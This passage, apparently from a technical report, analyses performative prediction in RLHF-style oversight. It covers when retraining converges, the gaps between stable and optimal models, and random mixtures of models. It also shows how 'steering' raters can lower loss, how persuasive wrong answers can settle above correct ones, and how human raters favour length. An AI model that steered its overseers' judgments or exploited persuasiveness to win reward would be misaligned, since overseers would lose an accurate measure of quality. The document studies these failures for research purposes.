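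When each round has a finite number of ratings, retraining ends up within some distance δ of the stable point but keeps moving around inside that range. The proof requires ε below γ/(2β) and on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^m$ samples per round, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. With ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is about 95 trillion samples. A representation of a chatbot's answer has far more than ten dimensions, so this bound is useless for oversight. Later results avoid this sample requirement. According to Farina and Perdomo, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved in 2020 that a model updated after each new data point also converges when ρ is below 1, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates.

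### Do reward models meet the conditions?

Sensitivity depends on the overseers. The rough estimates of b in the last section (0.08 to 0.75) are below 1, but they come from judgments of faces and dots. The conditions on the loss depend on the developers, and standard practice doesn't meet them.

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons, using as the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the overseer's choice. The curvature of this loss depends on the lead, the difference between the two scores. It is 0.25 for a lead of zero, about 0.1 for a lead of two points and less than 0.01 for a lead of five. The loss is also completely flat along parameter changes that raise both scores equally, because a comparison gives no information about them, so γ is zero. The squared loss has the same problem in models with many parameters, since a single rating can't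 determine all of them.

Developers can fix this with a penalty term $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from a reference point $\theta_0$, which adds α to the curvature. The proof above uses smoothness only for changes in the data, which the penalty doesn't affect, so a large enough α brings ρ below 1 for any ε. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the worked example with b = 1.5 and no cap on ratings, for instance, the score diverges without a penalty. With a loss of half the squared error and a penalty that pulls the score toward zero, it settles at 0.8 if α is 1 and at 0.27 if α is 2. The overseers and the answer are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developers' choice of α.

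A modest penalty can be enough for retraining to settle if the model's influence on its data is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that for convex losses and influence ε below 1, a suitable penalty strength α makes retraining converge to a point whose performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$.

A penalty of this kind doesn't solve the problem for neural networks, which most reward models are. Their loss isn't convex in the parameters, and very different parameters can produce the same scores. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured the distance between two models by their predictions. This also fits oversight better, since people react to what a system does and not to its weights. The paper's theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the prediction,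 with a gradient no larger than M. Retraining then converges to a unique set of predictions if $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M/\gamma$ is below 1, where C limits how much rarer any case can become than it was at the start. The theorem assumes that a blend of any two available models is also available, which is false for networks of a fixed size. With squared loss and networks that can closely approximate the ideal predictions, retraining still ends up near the stable predictions if the limit on influence is twice as strict.

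This guarantee requires a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence divides each squared change in probability by the old probability, so growth in rare cases counts heavily. If a type of answer goes from 40 to 50 percent of the data, it adds 0.025. If another type goes from 0.1 to 10 percent, it adds 9.8, and a type that was impossible before makes the divergence infinite. Training against a reward model tends to cause this kind of growth, because it pushes the system toward answers that were rare. Mofakhami and colleagues showed that the less strict earth mover's distance is not enough, since retraining can then alternate between two models forever, however small ε is.

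The pairwise loss fits this theorem poorly too. If leads can reach five points, γ/M is about 0.007, and the combined influence term $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ has to stay below that. The accompanying experiment had more favorable conditions. A network with six hidden units scored loan applicants, and rejected applicants redrew some of their features at random. The loop settled under the settings for which the theorem guarantees it.

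### Reusing earlier rounds' data

In the results so far, each model learns only from the latest round of data. Khorsandi and colleagues studied retraining on a mixture of several rounds, which has the same stable points. Under a version of the assumptions about predictions, weighting the last two rounds equally raises the threshold for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. They also proved a limit on how much any weighting of past rounds can speed up convergence. Under the 2020 assumptions, the distance on some problems shrinks at best by the factor ρ/2 per round. In their loan simulation, training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, and adding more rounds brought smaller gains.

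Whether reusing old data helps depends on the kind of influence. In the worked example with b = −1.5, fitting to the last two rounds dampens the overshooting enough for the score to converge. With b = 0.5, the score already approaches its resting point from one side. Reusing old data slows it, so the remaining distance falls by about 36 percent per round instead of 50.

In their simulation of repeated RLHF, Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. The benefit probably comes from having more data on more kinds of answer, since their simulated overseer never changes its standards.

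Mixing in data that the system doesn't influence lowers ε directly, and a later section covers such reference sets. Retraining can also settle under strong influence when the ratings contain a stable signal, as another section explains.

### Finding a single stable model can be intractable

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that when ρ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete in general. Methods other than retraining are therefore also unlikely to find one quickly in every case. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known fast method solves all of them. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and the best known is finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A fast method for finding stable models would also give a fast way to solve that problem and every other problem in the class.

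Finding a stable model can become hard when ρ is only slightly above 1, even with a plain quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. For a required accuracy of 0.001, it can be hard when ρ is about 1.07. If ρ exceeds 1 by much less than the required accuracy, efficient algorithms still exist, and some of them work where ordinary retraining stalls.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a limit on any method that learns about the loop only by deploying a model and refitting it to the resulting data. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computation.

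These are worst cases. In the one-answer example with b = 1.5, anyone can work out the stable score by hand, because the answer's rating depends only on its own score. The hard cases involve many parameters, each of which affects the data that determine the others. Nobody has shown whether real overseers create such cases. They plausibly do to some degree, since a person who gets used to one style of answer will judge many other answers differently. The result rules out any retraining schedule guaranteed to find a stable model quickly for every kind of strong influence.

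### Random mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by no longer requiring a single model. Their method comes from online learning, where a learner chooses a model in each round, then sees data and incurs a loss. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has *no regret* if the average regret per round shrinks to zero, even against an opponent who picks each round's data after seeing the model. Such an opponent can produce any reaction overseers might have, including sudden jumps.

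Suppose that a no-regret algorithm has produced T models, with developers deploying each of them in turn. Let μ be the mixture that picks one of these models at random, each with the same chance. Then, averaged over the random draws of data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')+\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}$$

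On the data that the mixture generates, no single model does better than the mixture by more than the average regret. By the definition of regret, the mixture's average loss on the data points that the developers drew exceeds any single model's by at most the regret divided by T. Each point was a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model caused, so the gap between the drawn data and the full distributions is due to chance and averages out to zero. The proof requires no assumption about how $D(\theta)$ varies with θ.

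In the loop with the relaxing overseers, retraining on only the latest data produced models that scored 0, 1, 0, 1. An equal mixture of those two models isn't stable, since each is wrong by 1 every time, while a constant score of 0.5 would be wrong by only 0.5. Retraining on all the data so far gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. These models approach 0.5, and the mixture of them becomes stable. The loop has settled only in the sense that refitting the model would gain nothing, since the overseers still relax in every other round and let faults through.

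The result assumes nothing about the overseers, but developers still need a no-regret algorithm, which requires assumptions about the model. Farina and Perdomo list several such algorithms for convex losses. Gradient descent leaves a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many deployments. Strong convexity improves this to roughly $\log T/T$. For the unpenalized pairwise loss, a slightly more elaborate algorithm reaches a similar rate, multiplied by the number of parameters. These guarantees cover a reward model if developers retrain only its last layer, because the loss is convex in that layer's parameters. They don't apply to a neural network that developers retrain in full.

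### What a mixture would mean for a deployed system

To use such a mixture, a company would keep all T versions of its reward model and the chatbots trained on them, and assign each conversation to one of the chatbots at random, each with probability 1/T. This would resemble the A/B tests that companies already run, except that the company would never end the test and pick one version. Stability would hold only on average. The company would have no reason to replace the whole set with one new model, but any one version might fit the ratings of its own answers badly.

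The guarantee also requires people to respond only to the version they got, but overseers who meet a different version every day carry their impressions from one to the next. Farina and Perdomo have a weaker guarantee for this case, which lets the data depend in any way on the entire history of deployments. Under it, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss over all T rounds on the data that actually came in. This doesn't mean that ratings have stopped drifting or that the same mixture would work in the next round.

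Overseers may also use chatbots from other companies. Earlier work on several developers required their combined influence to be small, with the squares of their individual ρ values adding up to less than 1. Four developers with ρ = 0.5 each don't meet this condition. If every developer uses a no-regret algorithm, however, the joint history of their models is stable regardless of how many developers there are, and no developer would have gained by switching to a fixed model of its own.

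### When the model is a policy that acts over many steps

A chatbot in a long conversation, or an agent working through a task, takes many steps, and each one affects what comes next. Performative reinforcement learning studies such systems when the deployed policy can change its own environment. The policy can change the rewards, as when overseers rate the same step differently, and the transitions (what happens after each step), as when users phrase their next request differently. In the original paper, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic proved that repeated optimization with a penalty term converges to a stable policy, one that is the best response to the environment it produces, if rewards and transitions both react weakly enough to the policy.

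*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that random mixtures remove the need for that condition here too, but only for a weaker kind of stability. A mixture is *locally* stable if developers see no benefit in changing policy when they judge each step in the situations that the deployed policies actually reach. Mandal's algorithm achieves this however the environment reacts, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Global* stability also requires that no policy leading to quite different situations would do better. Mandal constructed an environment where exact local stability is achievable, but for every mixture some other policy does better by at least a fixed margin.

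When transitions vary from round to round, learning without regret is computationally hard. If they vary only within a limited range, Mandal's method reaches global stability to within a gap proportional to that range, and no method that learns only from observed runs can remove the gap entirely. The gap disappears if the transitions don't change, however strongly the rewards react. So for mixtures of policies, overseers who change how they rate the same conversations are less of an obstacle to stability than users who change how the conversations go.

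## Is a stable point the best one available?

When retraining settles on a stable model, another model might still be better in either of two ways. It might be performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest performative risk (a model's loss on the ratings that its own use produces). Or it might be desirable, meaning that its scores come closer to true quality. A stable model need not be either. Researchers know about these gaps from proofs, small constructed examples and simulations, which can show that a gap is possible but not how large it is for real overseers.

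### Two kinds of answer

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal points with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same example can describe approval of a system that writes some answers with sources and some without. Before overseers have encountered the system, they approve a share 0.5 + μ of the answers with sources and 0.5 − μ of the others. The reward model has one parameter, θ, and predicts approval rates of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. Using the model pushes the actual rates further apart, to 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ.

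Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Developers who fit the model to uninfluenced verdicts get θ = 0.2, so it predicts approval rates of 70 and 30 percent. Once they deploy it, the actual rates move to 74 and 26 percent. The next fit is 0.24, then 0.248, and retraining settles at μ/(1−ε) = 0.25. The optimum is μ/(1−2ε) = 0.333.

The loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the verdict, which counts as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. It is the sum of miscalibration, the squared gap between the predicted and actual approval rates, and scatter, the variance of individual verdicts around the actual rate. When overseers approve a share $p$ of answers, scatter equals $p(1-p)$, which is largest when they approve half and zero when they approve all or none.

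| Model | Predicted approval, with sources | Actual approval, with sources | Miscalibration | Scatter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to uninfluenced verdicts, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates approval by almost 7 points. It still has the lowest loss, because its exaggerated prediction pushes the real approval rate further from 50 percent, which makes verdicts easier to predict. Developers could not keep this model through ordinary retraining, because refitting it to the ratings it had influenced would give 0.267, then 0.253, and eventually 0.25 again.

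Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of getting a low performative risk. *Learning* means fitting current conditions well, and *steering* means moving the data to where prediction is easier. On the stable model's data, the optimal model has a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than the stable model's. After the optimal model is deployed, the ratings shift and its loss falls by 0.0111, so its whole advantage comes from steering. In the earlier example where the score settled at 0.8, the scatter was the same at every score, so steering could not lower the loss.

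### How far apart can they be?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable point lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\|\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

Here $L_z$ is the maximum change in the loss per unit of change in a data point. To prove the result, we compare how much a model can reduce its loss by learning, which means fitting the current data better, with how much it can reduce its loss by steering, which means changing the data. Let $d$ be the distance between the two models.

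1. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, and the loss has curvature of at least γ. On those data, the optimal model's loss is therefore higher by at least $\gamma d^2/2$.
2. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, which lowers its loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$.
3. After the move, the optimal model does no worse than the stable model did on its own data. The fall in loss must therefore be at least as large as the rise, so $L_z\varepsilon d\ge\gamma d^2/2$, which gives the bound.

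The bound holds even if retraining doesn't converge, but it requires strong convexity. Unless developers add a penalty, the usual loss for comparisons has a γ of zero, which makes the bound infinite.

Even when γ is positive, the bound can be loose. In the approval example, γ and $L_z$ are both 2 if θ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the bound is 0.4, while the real distance is 0.083. At ε = 0.5 the bound would be 1, the width of the whole range, so it would rule nothing out. A wider range of parameters loosens the bound further, because $L_z$ usually grows with the range.

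### When retraining finds the worst model

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. To apply this to oversight, let θ be how far a system leans toward one of two writing styles, from −1 to 1. Overseers pick up a fraction ε of this lean, so their own lean is z = εθ. The loss is $-\theta z+\theta^2/2$, which falls when the two leans agree and rises with the size of the system's lean.

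Each retraining multiplies the lean by ε. With ε = 0.8, a lean of 1 becomes 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0, the only stable point. The performative risk is $(1/2-\varepsilon)\theta^2=-0.3\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0 and lowest when the lean is as large as allowed, in either direction. The difference in risk between the stable point and the best one is 0.3 if the lean can't exceed 1, and 30 if it can go up to 10. So there is no general limit on how much worse a stable point can be than the best one.

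A developer might well still prefer the stable point, where the system has no lean. If neither style is better, that is more desirable than the optimum, where the system is strongly biased and its overseers have adopted most of its bias.

The risk can curve downward although the loss curves upward because the model affects it twice, through its predictions and through the data. Write $R(\varphi,\theta)$ for the loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces, so that the performative risk is $R(\theta,\theta)$. For a single parameter, its curvature is

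$$R_{\theta\theta}+2R_{\varphi\theta}+R_{\varphi\varphi}$$

where the subscripts mark second derivatives. The first term is at least γ. The middle term measures how the slope in θ changes as the data move, and it can subtract up to 2εβ. The last term is zero in the example of the two styles. If it is never negative (Miller and colleagues' condition of *mixture dominance* ensures this), the risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β).

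That is half of γ/β, the threshold below which retraining always converges. Between the two thresholds, retraining reliably reaches a stable point, but that point may be the worst one. Perdomo and colleagues had already noticed, using a variant of the coin example, that the risk can be concave in this range. The risk in that variant is $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is concave once ε exceeds 0.5.

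Strong influence doesn't always have this effect. Miller and colleagues show that with squared loss and outcomes that shift in proportion to the model's parameters, the risk stays convex however strong the influence. With the earlier formula rating = q + b × s, where q = 0.4 and b = 1.5, retraining diverges, but the risk has a single lowest point at a score of −0.8. The prediction is accurate there only because it has lowered the rating from 0.4 to −0.8.

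### What minimizing the risk does to the raters

If developers did seek the optimum, how far would they move the people who provide the ratings? Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked this out for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as approval of one kind of answer. Measure all rates from 50 percent, so that 70 percent is 0.2. If people would approve at rate $s$ without influence, and the model predicts θ, the new rate is

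$$p=\alpha\theta+(1-|\alpha|)\,s$$

Approval rises with the prediction when α is positive and falls as the prediction rises when α is negative. The table applies their single-round formulas to an answer that 70 percent of uninfluenced overseers would approve.

| Influence α | Method | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fit to current ratings | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | Minimize performative risk | 76.7% | 71.3% |
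| 0.4 | Fit to current ratings | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | Minimize performative risk | 100% | 82% |
| −0.2 | Fit to current ratings | 70% | 62% |
| −0.2 | Minimize performative risk | 61.4% | 63.7% |

When approval follows the prediction, minimizing the risk exaggerates the prediction and moves people's approval in the same direction. When α is 0.5 or higher, the best prediction is always 0 or 100 percent. At α = 0.5, two answers with approval rates of 49 and 51 percent would get predictions of 0 and 100 percent, and their approval rates would become 24.5 and 75.5 percent. When people react against the prediction, the opposite happens, and minimizing the risk moves them less than ordinary fitting does.

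Ordinary fitting looks harmless for positive α because this formula averages the prediction with people's own view, so an accurate prediction changes nothing. Hardt's formula adds the score to the rating, so even an accurate score inflates it. The participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments moved toward the AI's answers, which fits averaging somewhat better than adding, but they were not rating a chatbot.

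When Tsoy and colleagues also let people's views carry over between rounds, the exaggeration persists in the long run. A developer who measures loss before people have reacted gains nothing from steering if only the current round counts. If later rounds count too, a biased prediction now can lower later loss by making outcomes more predictable.

Whether the shift does harm depends on the case. If a company overstates how well a drug works, the placebo effect may help patients, but the overstatement makes it harder to find the best drug. The formulas are exact only for one yes-or-no quantity with a linear response, and most assume the developer already knows how people respond.

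### How developers could look for the optimum

To find the optimum, developers must learn how people would respond to models they have not yet deployed. One approach, derivative-free optimization, is to deploy slightly altered versions of a model, compare their losses and move in the better direction. This can get stuck if the risk isn't convex, and for a model with $d$ parameters it takes on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ samples to get within $\Delta$ of the lowest risk.

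Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method instead. Developers first deploy randomly varied models and estimate how the data shift with the parameters. They then use that estimate to simulate how the data would respond to other models, and choose the best one. If the data shift in proportion to the parameters, this takes on the order of $d/\Delta$ samples. With 1,000 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is roughly a hundred thousand samples instead of ten billion, ignoring constant factors.

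In a simulation of loan applicants who react weakly, the two-stage and derivative-free methods both produced much more accurate classifiers than retraining. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants reacted very strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy and the derivative-free method failed. However, the simulated applicants responded exactly as the two-stage method assumes, and real overseers may not.

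When the risk isn't convex, developers have to search more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues for ruling out some models without deploying them. After deploying one model, developers can compute how any other model would do on the same data. The other model's performative risk differs from that figure by at most $L_z\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two models, so developers can discard clearly bad candidates. The search is still slow, since with ten dimensions the guarantee implies that halving the average excess loss takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

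All of these methods depend on variation in what developers deploy. If one fixed model gives each answer one score, developers can't tell how much the score influenced the ratings. In the earlier formula, deploying a score of 0 and then a score of 1 would produce average ratings of 0.4 and 0.9, from which developers could work out that q = 0.4 and b = 0.5. But overseers remember scores, so the second would have to go to overseers who had not seen the first. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how data change in response to a range of deployed models.

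For systems that act over many steps, a stable policy can also lie a fixed distance from the optimal one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first algorithm that reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time. It tries slightly altered policies to estimate which changes improve the return. The guarantee requires the return to include a bonus for varied behavior that outweighs the environment's reaction to the policy. It also requires every possible situation to occur with at least some minimum probability under every policy. Open-ended conversation has so many possible situations that this minimum would be close to zero, and the guarantee would be of little use.

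A developer's *performative power* is how far it can move people's data on average by changing its algorithm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under regularity conditions, this power limits how much more the developer can gain by steering people's data than by fitting current data. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none.

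### Neither one measures quality

Performative risk is not measured against true quality, so whether a stable or optimal score matches true quality depends on how the ratings respond. Suppose an answer has true quality 0.4 and uninfluenced overseers rate it correctly on average.

| How ratings respond to the score s | Stable score | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|
| The average rises by 0.5s, and scatter is constant | 0.8 | 0.8 |
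| The average doesn't change, and the standard deviation is 0.5s | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| The average rises by 0.5s, and the standard deviation is 0.5s | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The first case is the earlier worked example, where even the optimal score is twice the true quality. In the second case, which follows an example by Miller and colleagues, retraining reaches the true quality, but the optimal score is too low because lower scores make overseers disagree less. In the third case, the optimum equals the true quality, but only by coincidence. Overseers would rate the answer 0.6 on average, and if the standard deviation of their ratings were 0.4s, the optimum would be 0.49.

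In a more extreme example of theirs, the average outcome always equals the prediction, and outcomes vary more around that average the further the prediction is from zero. Every model is therefore stable, so retraining would never improve a poor one. The best model predicts zero for everything, because outcomes then don't vary at all.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however they influence the data. But he also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A low-risk model can also harm people in ways the loss doesn't count. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when applicants adjust their details to get a better decision, the optimal rule can maximize the *social burden*, the cost to qualified applicants of being accepted. That result assumes perfectly rational applicants,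 and the optimal rule is less harsh when their responses are modeled as noisy.

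## Can retraining settle where feedback no longer tracks quality?

Hardt proves that retraining can find the right ranking of outputs even if the system's influence far outweighs everything else in their ratings. It needs only a stable signal, a part of each rating that doesn't depend on the system. For oversight, this is reassuring if the system influences all ratings equally strongly and the stable signal is true quality. If either assumption fails, retraining can settle on a ranking that puts a worse answer first. The worked examples below apply these convergence proofs to made-up numbers. Studies of real raters mainly help show whether the stable signal is true quality.

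### The stable-signal model

Let $g$ be the stable signal of an output and $s_t$ the score it gets from the model deployed in round $t$. The output's average rating is then $g+b\,s_t$, where $b$ is the influence coefficient. In one of Hardt's examples, a video platform, the rating is the time visitors spend watching, the signal is the video's quality, and $b$ is positive because the platform displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently.

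Developers choose the next score $a$ to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large scores, whose strength is δ:

$$s_{t+1}=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\,(a-y)^2+\delta a^2$$

The slope of the error term is twice the gap between $a$ and the average rating, and the slope of the penalty is $2\delta a$. They cancel at

$$s_{t+1}=\frac{g+b\,s_t}{1+\delta}$$

So the penalty makes the model report the average rating divided by $1+\delta$. Setting $s_{t+1}=s_t$ gives the score that retraining leaves unchanged:

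$$s_\delta=\frac{g}{1+\delta-b}$$

Each round multiplies the distance to this score by $b/(1+\delta)$, so retraining converges from any starting score if $|b|$ is below $1+\delta$. Without a penalty, $b$ must lie between −1 and 1. With $\delta = 1$, the range widens to between −2 and 2, which is why the earlier loop with $b=1.5$ settled at 0.8 once developers added a penalty.

If $b$ is the same for every output, retraining divides every signal by the same number, so the stable scores keep the signals' order and proportions. Hardt describes a platform where clicks depend 90 percent on display ranking and 10 percent on item quality, and says that retraining will eventually settle on quality. In the formula, the signal is $0.1q$ and $b$ is 0.9, so the stable score is $0.1q/0.1=q$. Convergence is slow, however. If two videos have quality 0.6 and 0.4 and the first model wrongly scores them 0.2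 and 0.8, the better video doesn't take the lead until the fourteenth retraining.

The scores follow the same formulas if developers replace squared error with the usual logarithmic loss and the log-odds of approval equal a signal plus $b$ times the score. With $b=0.5$ and no penalty, influence doubles the log-odds, which moves approval rates away from 50 percent without changing the order of the answers. An answer that 70 percent of uninfluenced overseers would approve ends up with 84 percent approval, and one that 40 percent would approve ends up with 31 percent.

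Developers can recover the signal by multiplying the stable score by $1+\delta-b$. This requires knowing $b$, which they can estimate from successive rounds under conditions described in a later section.

### Rescaling the scores

Where only the ranking matters, as on a platform that decides what to show first, developers can rescale the scores after each retraining instead of adding a penalty. The scores of all outputs form a vector whose direction records the proportions between the scores. Developers stretch or shrink this vector to a fixed length before each deployment, so the next round of ratings is the signal plus $b$ times a vector of fixed length. Because the influence can't grow from round to round, the constant signal gradually turns the vector toward the signal's direction.

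If α is the strength of the signal, meaning the length of its own arrow, and $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the scores and the signal, then Hardt proves that

$$\tan\frac{\varphi_{t+1}}{2}\le\frac{b}{\alpha+b}\,\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2}$$

This holds for any positive $b$ unless the first scores point exactly opposite the signal. If influence is nine times as strong as the signal, scores that start at a right angle to the signal are within about 1 degree of it after 44 rounds. If influence is a hundred times as strong, guaranteeing the same closeness takes more than 460 rounds.

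The theorem doesn't cover overseers who mark down what the system favors. If $b$ is negative and twice as strong as the signal, a model with the right ranking gets ratings in exactly the reverse order. The next model learns the reversed ranking and gets ratings in the right order, so the ranking flips every round.

### When some answers persuade more than others

The system might influence ratings of a fluent argument about something unfamiliar far more than ratings of a short factual answer that anyone can check. The greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues is consistent with this, since people let conceptual errors through far more often than misspelled numbers.

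Hardt's paper gives a formula for this case. Each output has its own $b$, and its stable score is its signal divided by $1+\delta-b$. Hardt notes that the stable scores then need not be proportional to the signal. The paper has no numerical example, but the formula can be applied to one. Suppose that a plain correct answer has a signal of 0.6 and $b=0.1$, and a persuasive wrong answer has a signal of 0.4 and $b=0.6$. Assume also that both signals equal true quality, and that developers fit the first model to uninfluenced ratings and use no penalty.

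| Retraining rounds | Score of the plain correct answer | Score of the persuasive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.870 |
| in the limit | 0.667 | 1.000 |

The order reverses at the second retraining and stays reversed. Both values of $b$ are below 1, which meets the condition for convergence, but the loop converges to the wrong ranking.

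The wrong answer can end up with the higher stable score even when the difference in influence is smaller than this. With $b=0.1$ for the correct answer, any $b$ above 0.4 for the wrong one is enough. Glickman and Sharot's experiments give rough estimates of 0.08 for dots and 0.42 for faces. Using the first for the correct answer and the second for the wrong one, the stable scores would be 0.65 and 0.69. Those estimates come from different tasks, though, and nobody has measured how $b$ varies between answers to the same question.

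Uneven influence can also help. If the two answers swapped their values of $b$, the correct one would settle at 1.5 and the wrong one at 0.44. The outcome therefore depends on whether good or bad answers persuade more. Training gives some reason to worry, because the stable score is five times the signal when $b=0.8$ but only 1.1 times when $b=0.1$. A system that searches many possible answers for the highest score will tend to find answers with a large $b$, whether they are right or wrong.

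A penalty can restore the order, because it makes the differences in $b$ matter less:

| Penalty δ | Stable score, plain correct answer | Stable score, persuasive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.118 |

The correct answer leads for any δ above 0.6, but the threshold can be much higher for another pair of answers. If the wrong answer's signal were 0.55 instead of 0.4, δ would have to exceed 5.1. To choose δ, developers would need to know the signals and the influence on each answer, and if they knew those, they could rank the answers without retraining.

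The penalty also relies on people reacting to the size of the score. It keeps the deployed scores small, so $b$ times the score adds little to the rating. But a chatbot that always gives its highest-scoring answer behaves the same whether the scores are 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.08 and 0.07. RLHF falls somewhere between these cases because it weighs the scores against a separate penalty for drifting from the starting model. With smaller scores, the system changes less, so penalizing the scores amounts to training it less hard.

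Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. Hardt extends the theorem about direction to uneven influence, but one of the conditions is that when the scores are exactly proportional to the signal, the system's influence on the ratings is too. That condition fails here because the same score raises one answer's rating six times as much as the other's. If developers rescale the two scores each round so that their root mean square is 1, retraining settles at 0.72 for the correct answer and 1.22 for the wrong one.

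The score of one answer can also affect the ratings of others. Suppose that $b$ is 0.2 for both answers, but each point of score for the ornate wrong answer also takes 0.5 off the rating of the plain one, because overseers come to expect ornate answers. If the signals are still 0.6 for the plain answer and 0.4 for the ornate one, the plain answer settles at 0.44 and the ornate one at 0.5. Hardt's general formula covers this effect, and retraining converges quickly in this example, but it again ranks the wrong answer first.

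Influence can also change over time. Hardt proves that if $|b|$ stays below $1+\delta$ by some fixed margin, the effect of the starting point fades with retraining, and the scores settle if the signal and $b$ do. If persuasive answers gain influence with exposure, as the classifier did in the faces experiment, the ranking could be right for many rounds and then reverse.

### When the signal is a lasting bias

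The stable signal can include a bias that overseers already had. Suppose a short answer has true quality 0.6 and a padded one has 0.5, but overseers give the padded one an extra 0.2 for its length. The signals are then 0.6 and 0.7. If $b$ is 0.2 for both, the stable scores are 0.75 and 0.875. No penalty changes this order, and rescaling recovers the direction of the signal exactly, so the padded answer still ranks first.

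Length is the best-studied candidate for such a bias. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Before rating, participants had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety, and length was not among them. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings among answers to the same prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and close to zero for cautious wording. People also saw longer answers as more factual, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference to how factual an answer seemed.

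These are associations, and some of the preference for length may be sensible. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one may well have contained more of what the person wanted. The data also cannot show that this preference came before chatbots, because about nine in ten participants were already somewhat or very familiar with language models.

An experiment with lawyers comes closer to separating length from quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three levels of quality. The better version was almost always longer. They then regenerated the weaker versions to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the original lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The lawyers preferred the excellent version in 43.7 percent of these pairs, down from 70.3 percent.

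Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the excellent version's original lead over an even split was associated with length, though they caution that the longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis. In the original comparisons, lawyers were no more likely to choose the better version when the difference in length was large than when it was small, which suggests that they paid more attention to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. Feedback may therefore partly reflect a preference for length even when experts are judging work in their own field.

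The strength of the effect varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest length bias in the preference data it examined. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer answers.

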